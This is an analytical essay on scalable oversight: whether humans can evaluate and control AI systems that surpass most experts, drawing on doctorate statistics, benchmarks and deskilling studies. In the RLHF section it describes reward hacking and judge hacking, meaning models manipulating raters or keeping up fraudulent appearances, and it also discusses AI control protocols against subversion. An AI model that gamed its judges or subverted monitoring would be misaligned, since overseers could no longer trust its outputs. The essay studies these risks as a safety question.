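# Whether humans can evaluate and control AI systems that exceed most people's expertise

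## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. AI systems now write software, prove theorems and carry out research tasks better than most of the people who commission, approve or rely on the work could. Those people still have to decide what to accept. Since 2016, researchers have proposed several ways to help them, most of which use AI to check AI, but researchers disagree about how well any of them will work.

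The worry behind this research has a popular form. VandeHei (2026), in *Post-Comprehensible AI*, writes that fewer than a thousand people build the most advanced systems, that these systems solve problems which only tens of thousands of people comprehend, and that everyone else therefore depends on a small circle of insiders to learn what is possible and what is dangerous. The column gives no source for its figures. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

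1. Judging a piece of work reliably takes roughly the competence needed to produce it.
2. Few people can reach doctoral competence in any given field.
3. AI competence is rising in most fields, so the share of people above it shrinks.
4. People who cannot judge the work cannot detect or correct its errors.
5. So few people can understand, recognise or control advanced AI.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 1, to which there is a well-known reply. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on training AI systems with human feedback, Leike (2023) proposed the general principle that evaluating is easier than generating. A spectator can tell who is winning a match without being able to play, and a programmer can confirm a reported bug far more easily than find it. Leike conceded that there are exceptions, including some in cryptography. If the principle holds for most of the work AI systems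 do, the scarcity of doctorates matters much less than the argument requires.

Premise 2 is about single fields, and someone with a doctorate in one is still a layperson in nearly all the others. VandeHei adds that when a problem combines two specialisms, only dozens or hundreds of people may be fluent in both.

On premise 3, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. At that level, about one skilled adult in a hundred still does better. Shah and colleagues also see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level. Once a system surpasses the best person in a field, premise 2 no longer matters there, because no amount of schooling would produce a judge who meets the standard in premise 1.

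Premise 4 is weaker than it looks for errors with quick and visible consequences, since non-experts can tell that a bridge has failed when it falls down. It is stronger when the consequences come late. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of economic policy. People might eventually judge a policy by several years of growth, but that is far too slow for training a system.

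### Four abilities

The premises are about evaluating a system's output, but the conclusion also covers understanding that output, recognising superior ability and controlling the system, so the step from one to the other needs care. Evaluating an output means telling whether it is correct or acceptable. Understanding it means being able to explain why it is correct and what follows from it. Recognising superior ability means telling that a system is better at something than oneself. Controlling a system means being able to stop, correct or limit it, whether or not one understands its work.

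A casual player who keeps losing to the chess program on her phone can evaluate its results because, as Leike remarked of chess, finding out who won does not require understanding the strategy. After ten defeats, she also recognizes that the program is stronger than she is. But she understands almost nothing about its play. She cannot explain its individual moves or tell during the game whether they are good. She still has control over the program, since she can close it whenever she likes.

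Chess makes things easier for her because its rules determine the result. Mathematics now has a similarly clear test. VandeHei reports that an Anthropic mathematician used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that machines verified the proof in a day, although nobody, including the mathematician, fully understands yet how it works. Legal opinions and transport plans have no such test.

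People can also control a system to some extent without being able to evaluate its work. Shah and colleagues would treat a powerful system as a security team treats an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a line of research called AI control, whose protocols are meant to work even if the system tries to subvert them. But a reviewer who has the authority to stop a system has very little control in practice if they can't tell when it has gone wrong. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking.

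Researchers disagree about how much control people will keep over advanced AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people and organisations will hold most of the control, and that exercising it will make up a growing part of human work. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the most common method of training on human judgements, is far more pessimistic. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he said there was a reasonable chance that within a year developers would produce systems that humans would have very little chance of controlling. Part of the disagreement is about what kind of AI is coming. Christiano has in mind superintelligence, meaning systems much better than humans at almost everything, while the Knight essay considers superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent.

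### Three meanings of "shrinking"

The claim that ever fewer people can check AI work has three meanings, and each calls for a different remedy.

AI systems' work can also become too hard for existing experts to evaluate, and hiring more reviewers with the same expertise does not help with this. Leike illustrated the problem with a graph in which AI systems take on harder tasks as they progress, while the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate does not rise.

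VentureBeat's *The enterprise risk nobody is modeling* describes how the number of competent people might fall in advanced mathematics. Organisations stop needing mathematicians for daily work, the incentive to become one disappears, and fewer people can reason at the frontier of the field. Each decision along the way makes economic sense. This is a conjecture about incentives, and teaching and funding could counter the decline if someone chose to provide them.

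Human oversight can also fall short because there is more work than the available people can check. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post on an AI safety forum, is about AI systems that take a great many actions, each of which a person could understand given enough time. Reviewers then label too little for the money (a throughput problem) and deliver their verdicts too late (a latency problem). Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. Adding reviewers helps with this problem, as does checking a sample.

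In practice, it is hard to tell whether work is too difficult for people to review or whether there is too much of it. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists these as separate reasons why supervision fails: the agent works faster than a person can review, or it works outside the reviewer's expertise. The Riemann proof could be an example of either. VandeHei says that understanding it could take years, which could mean that mathematicians lack the ability or only the time.

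### How human judgement enters training

Human judgement matters when an AI system is trained as well as when it is used. Developers usually build it into the system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Training then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. This process measures whether raters like an answer rather than whether it is right, so it works to the extent that raters prefer right answers.

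When raters misjudge answers, training can reward their mistakes. Suppose a rater gives an answer *y* the score *r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + *e*(*y*), where *q* is the answer's real quality and *e* is the rater's error. Training pushes the model towards answers with a high *r*. If the errors are random, they largely cancel over thousands of ratings. But if they depend on some feature of the answer, such as a confident tone that raters mistake for accuracy, the model can raise its score by increasing *e* as well as *q*. On a question too hard for the model to answer well, increasing *e* may be easier.

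*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives reasons to expect this damaging kind of error. Feedback on very capable systems will typically have unknown biases, and different raters can make the same mistakes, so adding raters does not average them out.

Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot might switch off its vision or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. Reward hacking is called judge hacking when the errors are those of a human or model judge. For example, Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances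 or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The harms that Shah and colleagues want to prevent include confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though the system has the knowledge to tell that they are wrong.

Some training avoids the problem. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a program can score a game of Go without human judgment, but that most useful tasks have no such automatic score.

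### Ground truth and sandwiching

To test whether a method of supervision works, experimenters need ground truth, meaning a correct answer that they know and the judge does not. Leike argued that a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate directly, and have a known answer. The last two requirements are hard to meet together, because it is unclear who could supply the answer to a task that people cannot evaluate.

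Leike proposed testing evaluators with planted errors. Experimenters would take a real response from a model, introduce a subtle flaw, and show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version, with or without AI help. Because the experimenters know where the flaw is, they can count how often evaluators find it. Planted flaws may differ from those models produce on their own, as a member of Leike's audience objected.

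The other approach is sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues worked it out in detail in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Experimenters pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts must get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They keep trying until they are convinced they have succeeded. Clinicians then check the result, and if the non-experts were wrong, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is a method dependable enough that non-experts succeed on the first attempt and experts are no longer needed.

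The argument then depends on techniques that succeed under these conditions also succeeding in domains where no expert exists, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls a hope. Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) still assumed that AI systems had not surpassed human experts and that people could mostly supply the correct answers. If AI systems surpass the experts in a field, researchers can no longer run the experiment there.

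### From costly judgement to impossible judgement

The term scalable oversight originally had a more modest meaning. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for cases in which designers can evaluate what they want, but not often. A user could spend hours inspecting an office that a robot had cleaned and then say how happy she was with the result. Nobody can do that for every training example, so designers rely on easier checks, such as "is there any visible dirt on the floor?" The paper mainly suggested showing the system its true reward only a small fraction of the time, say one time in ten, and having it learn which easily checked signals predict that reward the rest of the time. Amodei and colleagues assumed that a human with enough time could judge the result.

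Two years later Christiano and colleagues dropped that assumption. They described tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, which a single person can neither do nor understand well enough to judge. In their proposal, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model trains on the combined answer, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better model. They tested the method on five toy problems, using a hand-written program in place of the person, and acknowledged that this did not show whether people can split up real tasks.

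Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI that may be better than its human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, and many researchers now use that definition. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem both to an older concern, the cost of frequent human evaluation, and to the complexity of what people have to evaluate. Google DeepMind calls the field amplified oversight.

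Most of the experiments use one of three types of method. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge. In AI-assisted review, a model points out possible flaws and the human decides whether they are real. In weak-to-strong supervision, a stronger model trains on labels from a weaker supervisor, and researchers hope it will become more accurate than those labels.

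Specialists differ sharply on the prospects. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an exchange at a conference in August 2026 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, said that current human institutions cannot align superhuman systems. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the debate method, signalled strong disagreement. Christiano told Patel that better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach is more likely than not to let humans control superintelligence.

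### Which evidence can test which premise

Premise 1, that judging work takes about as much competence as producing it, can be tested in the most ways. Theory can establish how much easier checking is than producing in idealised cases. Experiments in which non-experts rate AI work or judge debates measure the difference for real people, on questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Other experiments put a weak model in the human's place. This lets researchers widen the gap in ability between supervisor and system as much as they want, which is hard to do with people, but a weak model may not make the same mistakes as a person.

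Population statistics show how scarce doctoral competence is (premise 2), and studies of people who learn or work with AI show whether that competence is likely to last. Premise 3 depends on measurements of AI performance, of which the mathematics of autumn 2026 is an extreme case. Research on how laypeople choose which experts to believe tests premise 4, because people who cannot judge the work themselves may still catch its errors by relying on someone who can. For the conclusion, computer-checked proofs show how far people can evaluate work they do not understand, and the record of human review inside AI companies shows how much control people keep when the work exceeds its reviewers' capacity.

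## How many people can judge doctoral-level work

About 1.2% of 25-to-64-year-olds hold a doctorate in the countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy states. About 41% of that age group have a tertiary education, and the OECD's *To what level have adults studied?* reports that 3% of those with a tertiary education had a doctorate in 2024. The share varies considerably between countries. *Population aged 25 to 64, by highest attained level of education*, a table that Germany's research ministry (BMFTR) compiles from OECD data, lists Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom at 2% and Switzerland at 3%.

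The share rose from 0.9% in 2014 to 1.3% in 2022, or a little over 4% a year (Sarrico, *What Does the Future Hold for Doctoral Graduates in Europe and Beyond?*, 2024). The 2024 figure is based on a rounded number and is too coarse to show whether the rise has continued. Universities in OECD countries awarded 158,000 doctorates in 2000, 247,000 in 2012 (OECD, *Who are the doctorate holders and where do their qualifications lead them?*) and 276,800 in 2017 (OECD, *What are the characteristics and outcomes of doctoral graduates?*, 2019). Researchers, including engineers and managers who design research projects, also grew from 0.8% of employment in 2015 to 1.1% in 2024 in the average OECD country (OECD, 2026).

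So the number of qualified people was not falling up to 2024. These figures don't support VentureBeat's conjecture that the number of people competent in mathematics is declining, although they are too old to show any effect of the AI results of 2026. They are compatible with a different claim, that the share of people who are better than AI is shrinking because AI is improving. Adding 4% more qualified people a year cannot make up for AI surpassing them within a year or two, as happened on the science test described below.

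Training more people would take a long time to help. The OECD found that the median student enters a doctoral programme at 29, and in Canada only about half of entrants finish within six years. If a government doubled its doctoral places in 2027, most of the extra students would graduate after 2032.

Doctorates are also spread unevenly across fields. Natural sciences, mathematics and statistics together accounted for 23% of new doctorates in 2017, engineering and health for 17% each, and information and communication technology for 4%. AI systems produce a great deal of work in computing, which has few doctorates, though many excellent programmers never sought one.

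### People who could earn a doctorate but have not

Premise 2 of the argument is that few people *can* reach doctoral competence, but attainment figures only show how many people have earned a doctorate. The OECD cautions that counting advanced qualifications alone misses some people who do research or are ready to.

Completion rates are one rough way to estimate how many more people have the ability. In Statistics Canada's *The doctoral degree experience in Canada* (2025), 72% of students who began a doctorate in 2011/12 graduated within ten years. The rate was 79% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 66% in other fields. Older American figures are lower. Sowell (2008) reported a ten-year rate of 57% for students who started between 1992 and 1995, and the Council of Graduate Schools' *The Crucial Issue of Doctoral Non-completion* breaks it down by field, from 49.3% in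 the humanities to 63.6% in engineering.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that 2.3% of young adults would enter a doctoral programme if entry patterns held. At completion rates of 57% to 72%, about 1.3% to 1.7% of young adults would graduate. The other 0.6% to 1% would not finish, although a university had judged them able to start. Even if all of them could judge doctoral-level work, the pool would be only 2.3% of adults, roughly twice its present size.

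That estimate is weak in both directions. Some people who leave a programme lacked the ability to finish, but others ran out of money, had children or found a better job. In Canada, 88% of students who took one year off still graduated within ten years, against 28% of those who took three, and that gap is not a measure of intelligence. *The Graduation Part II*, a study of graduate programmes of all kinds in Texas, found large differences between institutions and between fields, which also suggests that completion depends on much besides talent. More importantly, the calculation leaves out everyone who never applied, including groups that, Sarrico noted, do not even consider a doctorate. Completion rates can't show how many of these people would have succeeded.

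The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills avoids this problem by testing a sample of all adults. In its 2023 round, about 14% reached the top two levels in numeracy, ten times the share with doctorates. But the survey tests the literacy, numeracy and problem-solving used at work, and a high score is weak evidence that someone could learn to follow a proof in algebraic geometry. The survey is more useful as a reason not to rely on counts of degrees. The OECD (2025) observed that rising educational attainment has not always brought stronger skills, so the number of doctorates may grow faster than competence, even without any loss of skill from relying on AI.

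The evidence on how many people could reach doctoral competence is thin, and is consistent with 2% of adults or several times that many. Even the larger figure would be a minority. Competence also takes years of study, so people who could have earned a doctorate in immunology but did not cannot review immunology research now.

### More knowledge, narrower experts

Someone with a doctorate knows one small area well, and these areas may be getting smaller. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying longer or by specializing more narrowly, but those who specialize need colleagues who know the rest.

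Jones tested this on a large dataset on inventors. Over time, inventors made their first invention at an older age, specialised more, and worked in larger teams. Across technical fields, specialisation and teamwork were greater where inventions drew on a deeper body of knowledge, but the age at first invention hardly varied. He argued that people in deeper fields cope by narrowing what they learn rather than by studying longer.

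The data are about inventing, and reviewing may require less knowledge. But if the finding also applies to reviewing, the number of experts per field can fall while the total rises. The number of doctorate holders increased by 41% between 2014 and 2022. If the number of distinct fields had grown by 50% over the same period, the average field would have ended up with 6% fewer doctorate holders.

A team of four specialists can judge a paper that none of them could judge alone, if each part of it falls within one of their fields. But each must trust the others' verdicts, and all four may miss an error in how two parts fit together.

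### How much could the experts review?

If 1.3% of adults aged 25 to 64 hold doctorates, a country with 30 million people in that age group, somewhat more than Spain has, would have 390,000 doctorate holders. If knowledge were divided into 200 fields of equal size, each narrow enough that someone with a doctorate in it could judge most questions in it, each field would have 1,950 potential judges. The figure of 200 is a guess, and a conservative one, because mathematics would get only a few fields.

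If each adult received one AI answer a month that takes doctoral knowledge to judge, there would be 360 million such answers a year, or 1.8 million per field. At half an hour per answer, checking them would take reviewers in each field 900,000 hours a year.

People with doctorates have other jobs, but if each spent 100 hours a year reviewing, about two hours a week, they could check 22% of the answers.

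| Hours each expert gives per year | AI answers per field per year | Hours available | Hours needed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 million | 195,000 | 900,000 | 22% |
| 1,600 (full time) | 1.8 million | 3.12 million | 900,000 | all |
| 1,600 (full time) | 180 million | 3.12 million | 90 million | 3.5% |

Whether reviewers can keep up depends most on the volume of answers. At a modest one answer per adult per month, full-time reviewers could handle more than three times the total. A hundred times that volume would overwhelm them, even if every doctorate holder in the country gave up all other work. AI agents that run all day without being prompted could easily produce that much.

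The number of fields does not affect the share of answers checked. With 400 fields instead of 200, each would have half as many judges and half as many answers. Specialisation lowers the share when experts and answers are distributed differently across fields. If 4% of the doctorate holders are in computing, as among the graduates of 2017, there are 15,600 computing experts, with 1.56 million hours to give at 100 hours each. If a quarter of the AI answers concern software, checking those takes 45 million hours, and the computing experts can cover 3.5% of them. Experts in fields with fewer answers per expert have time to spare, but they cannot usefully check code.

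Specialisation also matters a great deal in countries with few experts. The OECD put the share of doctorate holders in Mexico at 0.1% or less. At that rate, the same 30 million adults would include an average of at most 150 judges per field, and some smaller fields would have none.

### Experts and non-experts on the same questions

The calculation assumes that people outside a field cannot judge questions in it. The best-known measurement of this comes from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which Rein and colleagues built in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection (2026)* describes the design. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option multiple-choice questions meant to be hard to look up. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered them, as did highly skilled people from outside it. The outsiders could use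 the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

The experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%, while guessing would yield 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the experts knew 53% of the answers and the outsiders 12%. The outsiders' intelligence, research training and access to a search engine did little to make up for not having studied the subject.

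The gap between experts and outsiders is probably wider on GPQA than on ordinary doctoral-level work, because its questions were meant to be ones that outsiders could not answer. It is wider still on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that has become a standard test for new models. Diamond contains only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This makes it a cleaner test for AI, but selecting questions this way raises those experts' score and lowers the outsiders', so neither score is a fair human baseline.

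GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.7% by December 2024. It also cites the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which concluded that leading models match or exceed people on doctoral-level science questions. An independent audit by the research group Epoch AI found most of the Diamond questions valid, so faulty questions do not explain the result. AI went from well below the experts to above them in roughly a year on short science questions with a definite answer.

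An expert's disagreement is weaker evidence of an error when the system is more accurate than she is. If a system is right on 88% of questions, an expert is right on 74%, and their errors are independent, then the system is right and the expert wrong on 23% of questions, while the reverse is true on 9%. An expert who rejected every answer that differed from her own would reject more than two right answers for each wrong one. This is only an illustration, because the two accuracy figures come from different sets of questions. The 74% is the GPQA experts' score after discounting mistakes that they recognised afterwards.

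A good reviewer reads the system's reasoning, looks for the step that fails, and may change her mind. GPQA instead measured people answering questions without seeing anyone else's argument, which is a different task from checking an answer. An outsider who could not have found the right answer may still spot a contradiction in a wrong one. But a persuasive explanation could also lead her to accept a wrong answer that she would never have chosen herself. We can't tell from the 34% which effect is larger.

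### Errors in the answer keys

Experts have to supply the answers used to score such a test, and experts make mistakes. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older and easier multiple-choice test covering many subjects, have errors in the official answer.

Humanity's Last Exam is an attempt to write questions at the limit of what experts know. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers recruited nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions and required a detailed solution with each question. They first gave each question to several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the remaining questions in two rounds. The public set has 2,500 questions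 in over a hundred subjects.

In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for science, examined the chemistry and biology questions without images and estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. FutureHouse used an AI agent to search the literature and had human experts check a sample of its verdicts, so the estimate relies partly on AI review and may be inaccurate. It identified one likely cause of the errors: reviewers were told they did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

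Another likely cause is the filter, which kept only questions that AI models failed. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question stays in. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. Suppose those attempts were 70,000 separate questions and 5% had a wrong official answer. Nearly all of these 3,500 would pass the filter, and they would make up more than a quarter of the 13,000. So even if experts rarely make mistakes, their mistakes can be a large share of the cases where AI disagrees with them.

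Errors also occur in mathematics. Epoch AI found some in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems by professional mathematicians, when reviewers rechecked a random sample.

GPQA is good evidence that experts judge much better than laypeople. But an expert's verdict is less reliable than premise 1 of the argument assumes. Doctoral competence may be necessary for judging some work but not sufficient, particularly when the reviewer has only five minutes.

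### How many judges does control require?

Experts are scarce, so they can check only a limited number of answers one by one. Controlling an AI system may require far fewer checks. Few airline passengers can inspect a jet engine, but engines are fairly well controlled because a few thousand inspectors can ground an aircraft.

In the country described above, suppose 5% of the AI's answers in a field are wrong. Reviewers who checked a random sample of about 1,800 answers could estimate that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This would take them about 900 hours, less than 1% of the time the field's experts could offer at 100 hours each. They would need the same size sample even if the AI produced a hundred times as many answers. If the error rate was too high, an authority with the power to withdraw the system could do so.

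Sampling is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic errors. If one answer in 100,000 would cause a disaster, a sample of 1,800 has less than a 2% chance of including one. Sampling also measures only the errors that reviewers notice. If reviewers miss a third of the errors and raise no false alarms, an error rate of 5% looks like 3.3%, and having the same reviewers check more answers does not correct the estimate.

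## Whether using AI weakens the skill needed to check it

Fewer people could be able to check AI work if AI takes over the tasks that would have taught them how. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a similar problem in automated industrial processes. Designers automate a job because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely run the process by hand get worse at it. When they do have to take over, something unusual has often gone wrong, so they need more skill than before. The paper also notes that the first people to monitor an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors lack.

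Monitoring an automated system takes skill that people maintain through practice, and automation takes away that practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies this to AI. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and who may stop noticing when a contract leaves out something important. If this is right, better AI can lead to worse oversight, because people hand over more of the work.

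Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to miss what it fails to flag, even when evidence of an error is available. People can show it without having lost any skill. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, although they had the information they needed to catch the system's mistake. Practice helps people who have forgotten how to check, but it doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias.

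### Learning with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether software developers learn less when AI helps them. The 52 developers, mostly junior, had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, the Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that the tasks required. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. The developers had 35 minutes to build two features and then took a quiz without AI.

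Developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average developer who worked without AI did better than about 77% of those who used it. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions. This matters for oversight because a reviewer has to be able to find errors but doesn't need to remember a library's commands. Anthropic suggests that the developers without AI learned to debug by making more mistakes and fixing them.

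The effect seems to depend on how people use the assistant. The researchers used screen recordings to sort 24 of the AI users by how they worked. Twelve relied on the assistant to write or debug their code and averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other twelve asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and they averaged about 69%, much like the developers who had no AI. But participants chose how to work, so the stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it cannot show whether the gap would persist over months of work.

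Students who use AI can also do worse without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a tutor based on GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had practised without AI. A version of the tutor instructed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. It used the same model, so any company that offers an AI tutor could do something similar.

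AI can also build skill when the learner does the work. In another trial from the same review, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. According to the review, it is plausible that people learn when they do the thinking themselves rather than leaving it to AI. This has not been directly established, because the experiments varied what the AI system offered and did not fully measure how people thought.

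There is less evidence about learning outside experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practised differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI help, but could not establish that AI was the cause.

### Doctors who already have the skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors can lose a skill they already have. It covers 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and from then on it was switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 that the doctors performed without it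 in the three months after.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate among patients they examined without the software was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

However, this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in a period of similar length. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting each patient. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if their earlier rates had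 been unusually high by chance.

The results with the software switched on are puzzling too. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. In randomised trials, such software had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. The doctors may have become less attentive, with the software making up for only part of the decline. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case some of the apparent loss of skill was not real.

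In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the findings more favourably, as "skill reallocation". When software reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. This becomes unsafe if they can no longer cope when the software is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as generating hypotheses rather than reaching firm conclusions.

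A newer study from Norway found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

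The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for about half of their colonoscopies while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone.

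If so, the Polish doctors may have lost attention rather than ability. Lost attention would be easier to reverse but would still be a problem for oversight, because people have to catch an AI system's errors while they are using it. The evidence so far is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but doctors can improve for other reasons in that time.

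### Learning from a system that is better than any human

AI can also teach experts things that no human could have taught them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for concepts that it used in its play and that they could teach to another AI program. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept.

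Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best players in the world. They first tried a set of puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's position and made a queen sacrifice possible later. After seeing the program's analysis, the grandmaster could explain why the detour was better.

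The percentages come from a small sample, with 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The study had no control group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Still, the result counts against the idea that people can never understand work beyond their current ability. It is weaker evidence on whether they could supervise a system that produces such work, because even after the lesson, four elite players chose AlphaZero's move less than half the time, and few people could have followed the lesson at all.

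### Whether enough people will still want to learn

People may also decide that a skill is no longer worth learning. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he saw a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost".

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three graduate students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months, and 9% said it had gone up, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. Among respondents, 77% felt less motivated to do research. They answered before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

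The sample behind these results may not be typical. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that the questionnaire was meant for the authors' own department but spread beyond it. Participation was voluntary, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, many of whom were optimistic.

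The main question also measures only the direction of the change, not its size. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. Also, many people who think about leaving stay. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had already decided to.

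Career intentions can also shift quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. *Before the Exodus?* reports a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists after major changes to American science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. Neither survey shows how many people actually left. A mathematician who leaves a university for a technology company can still check proofs if the new employer wants that work done.

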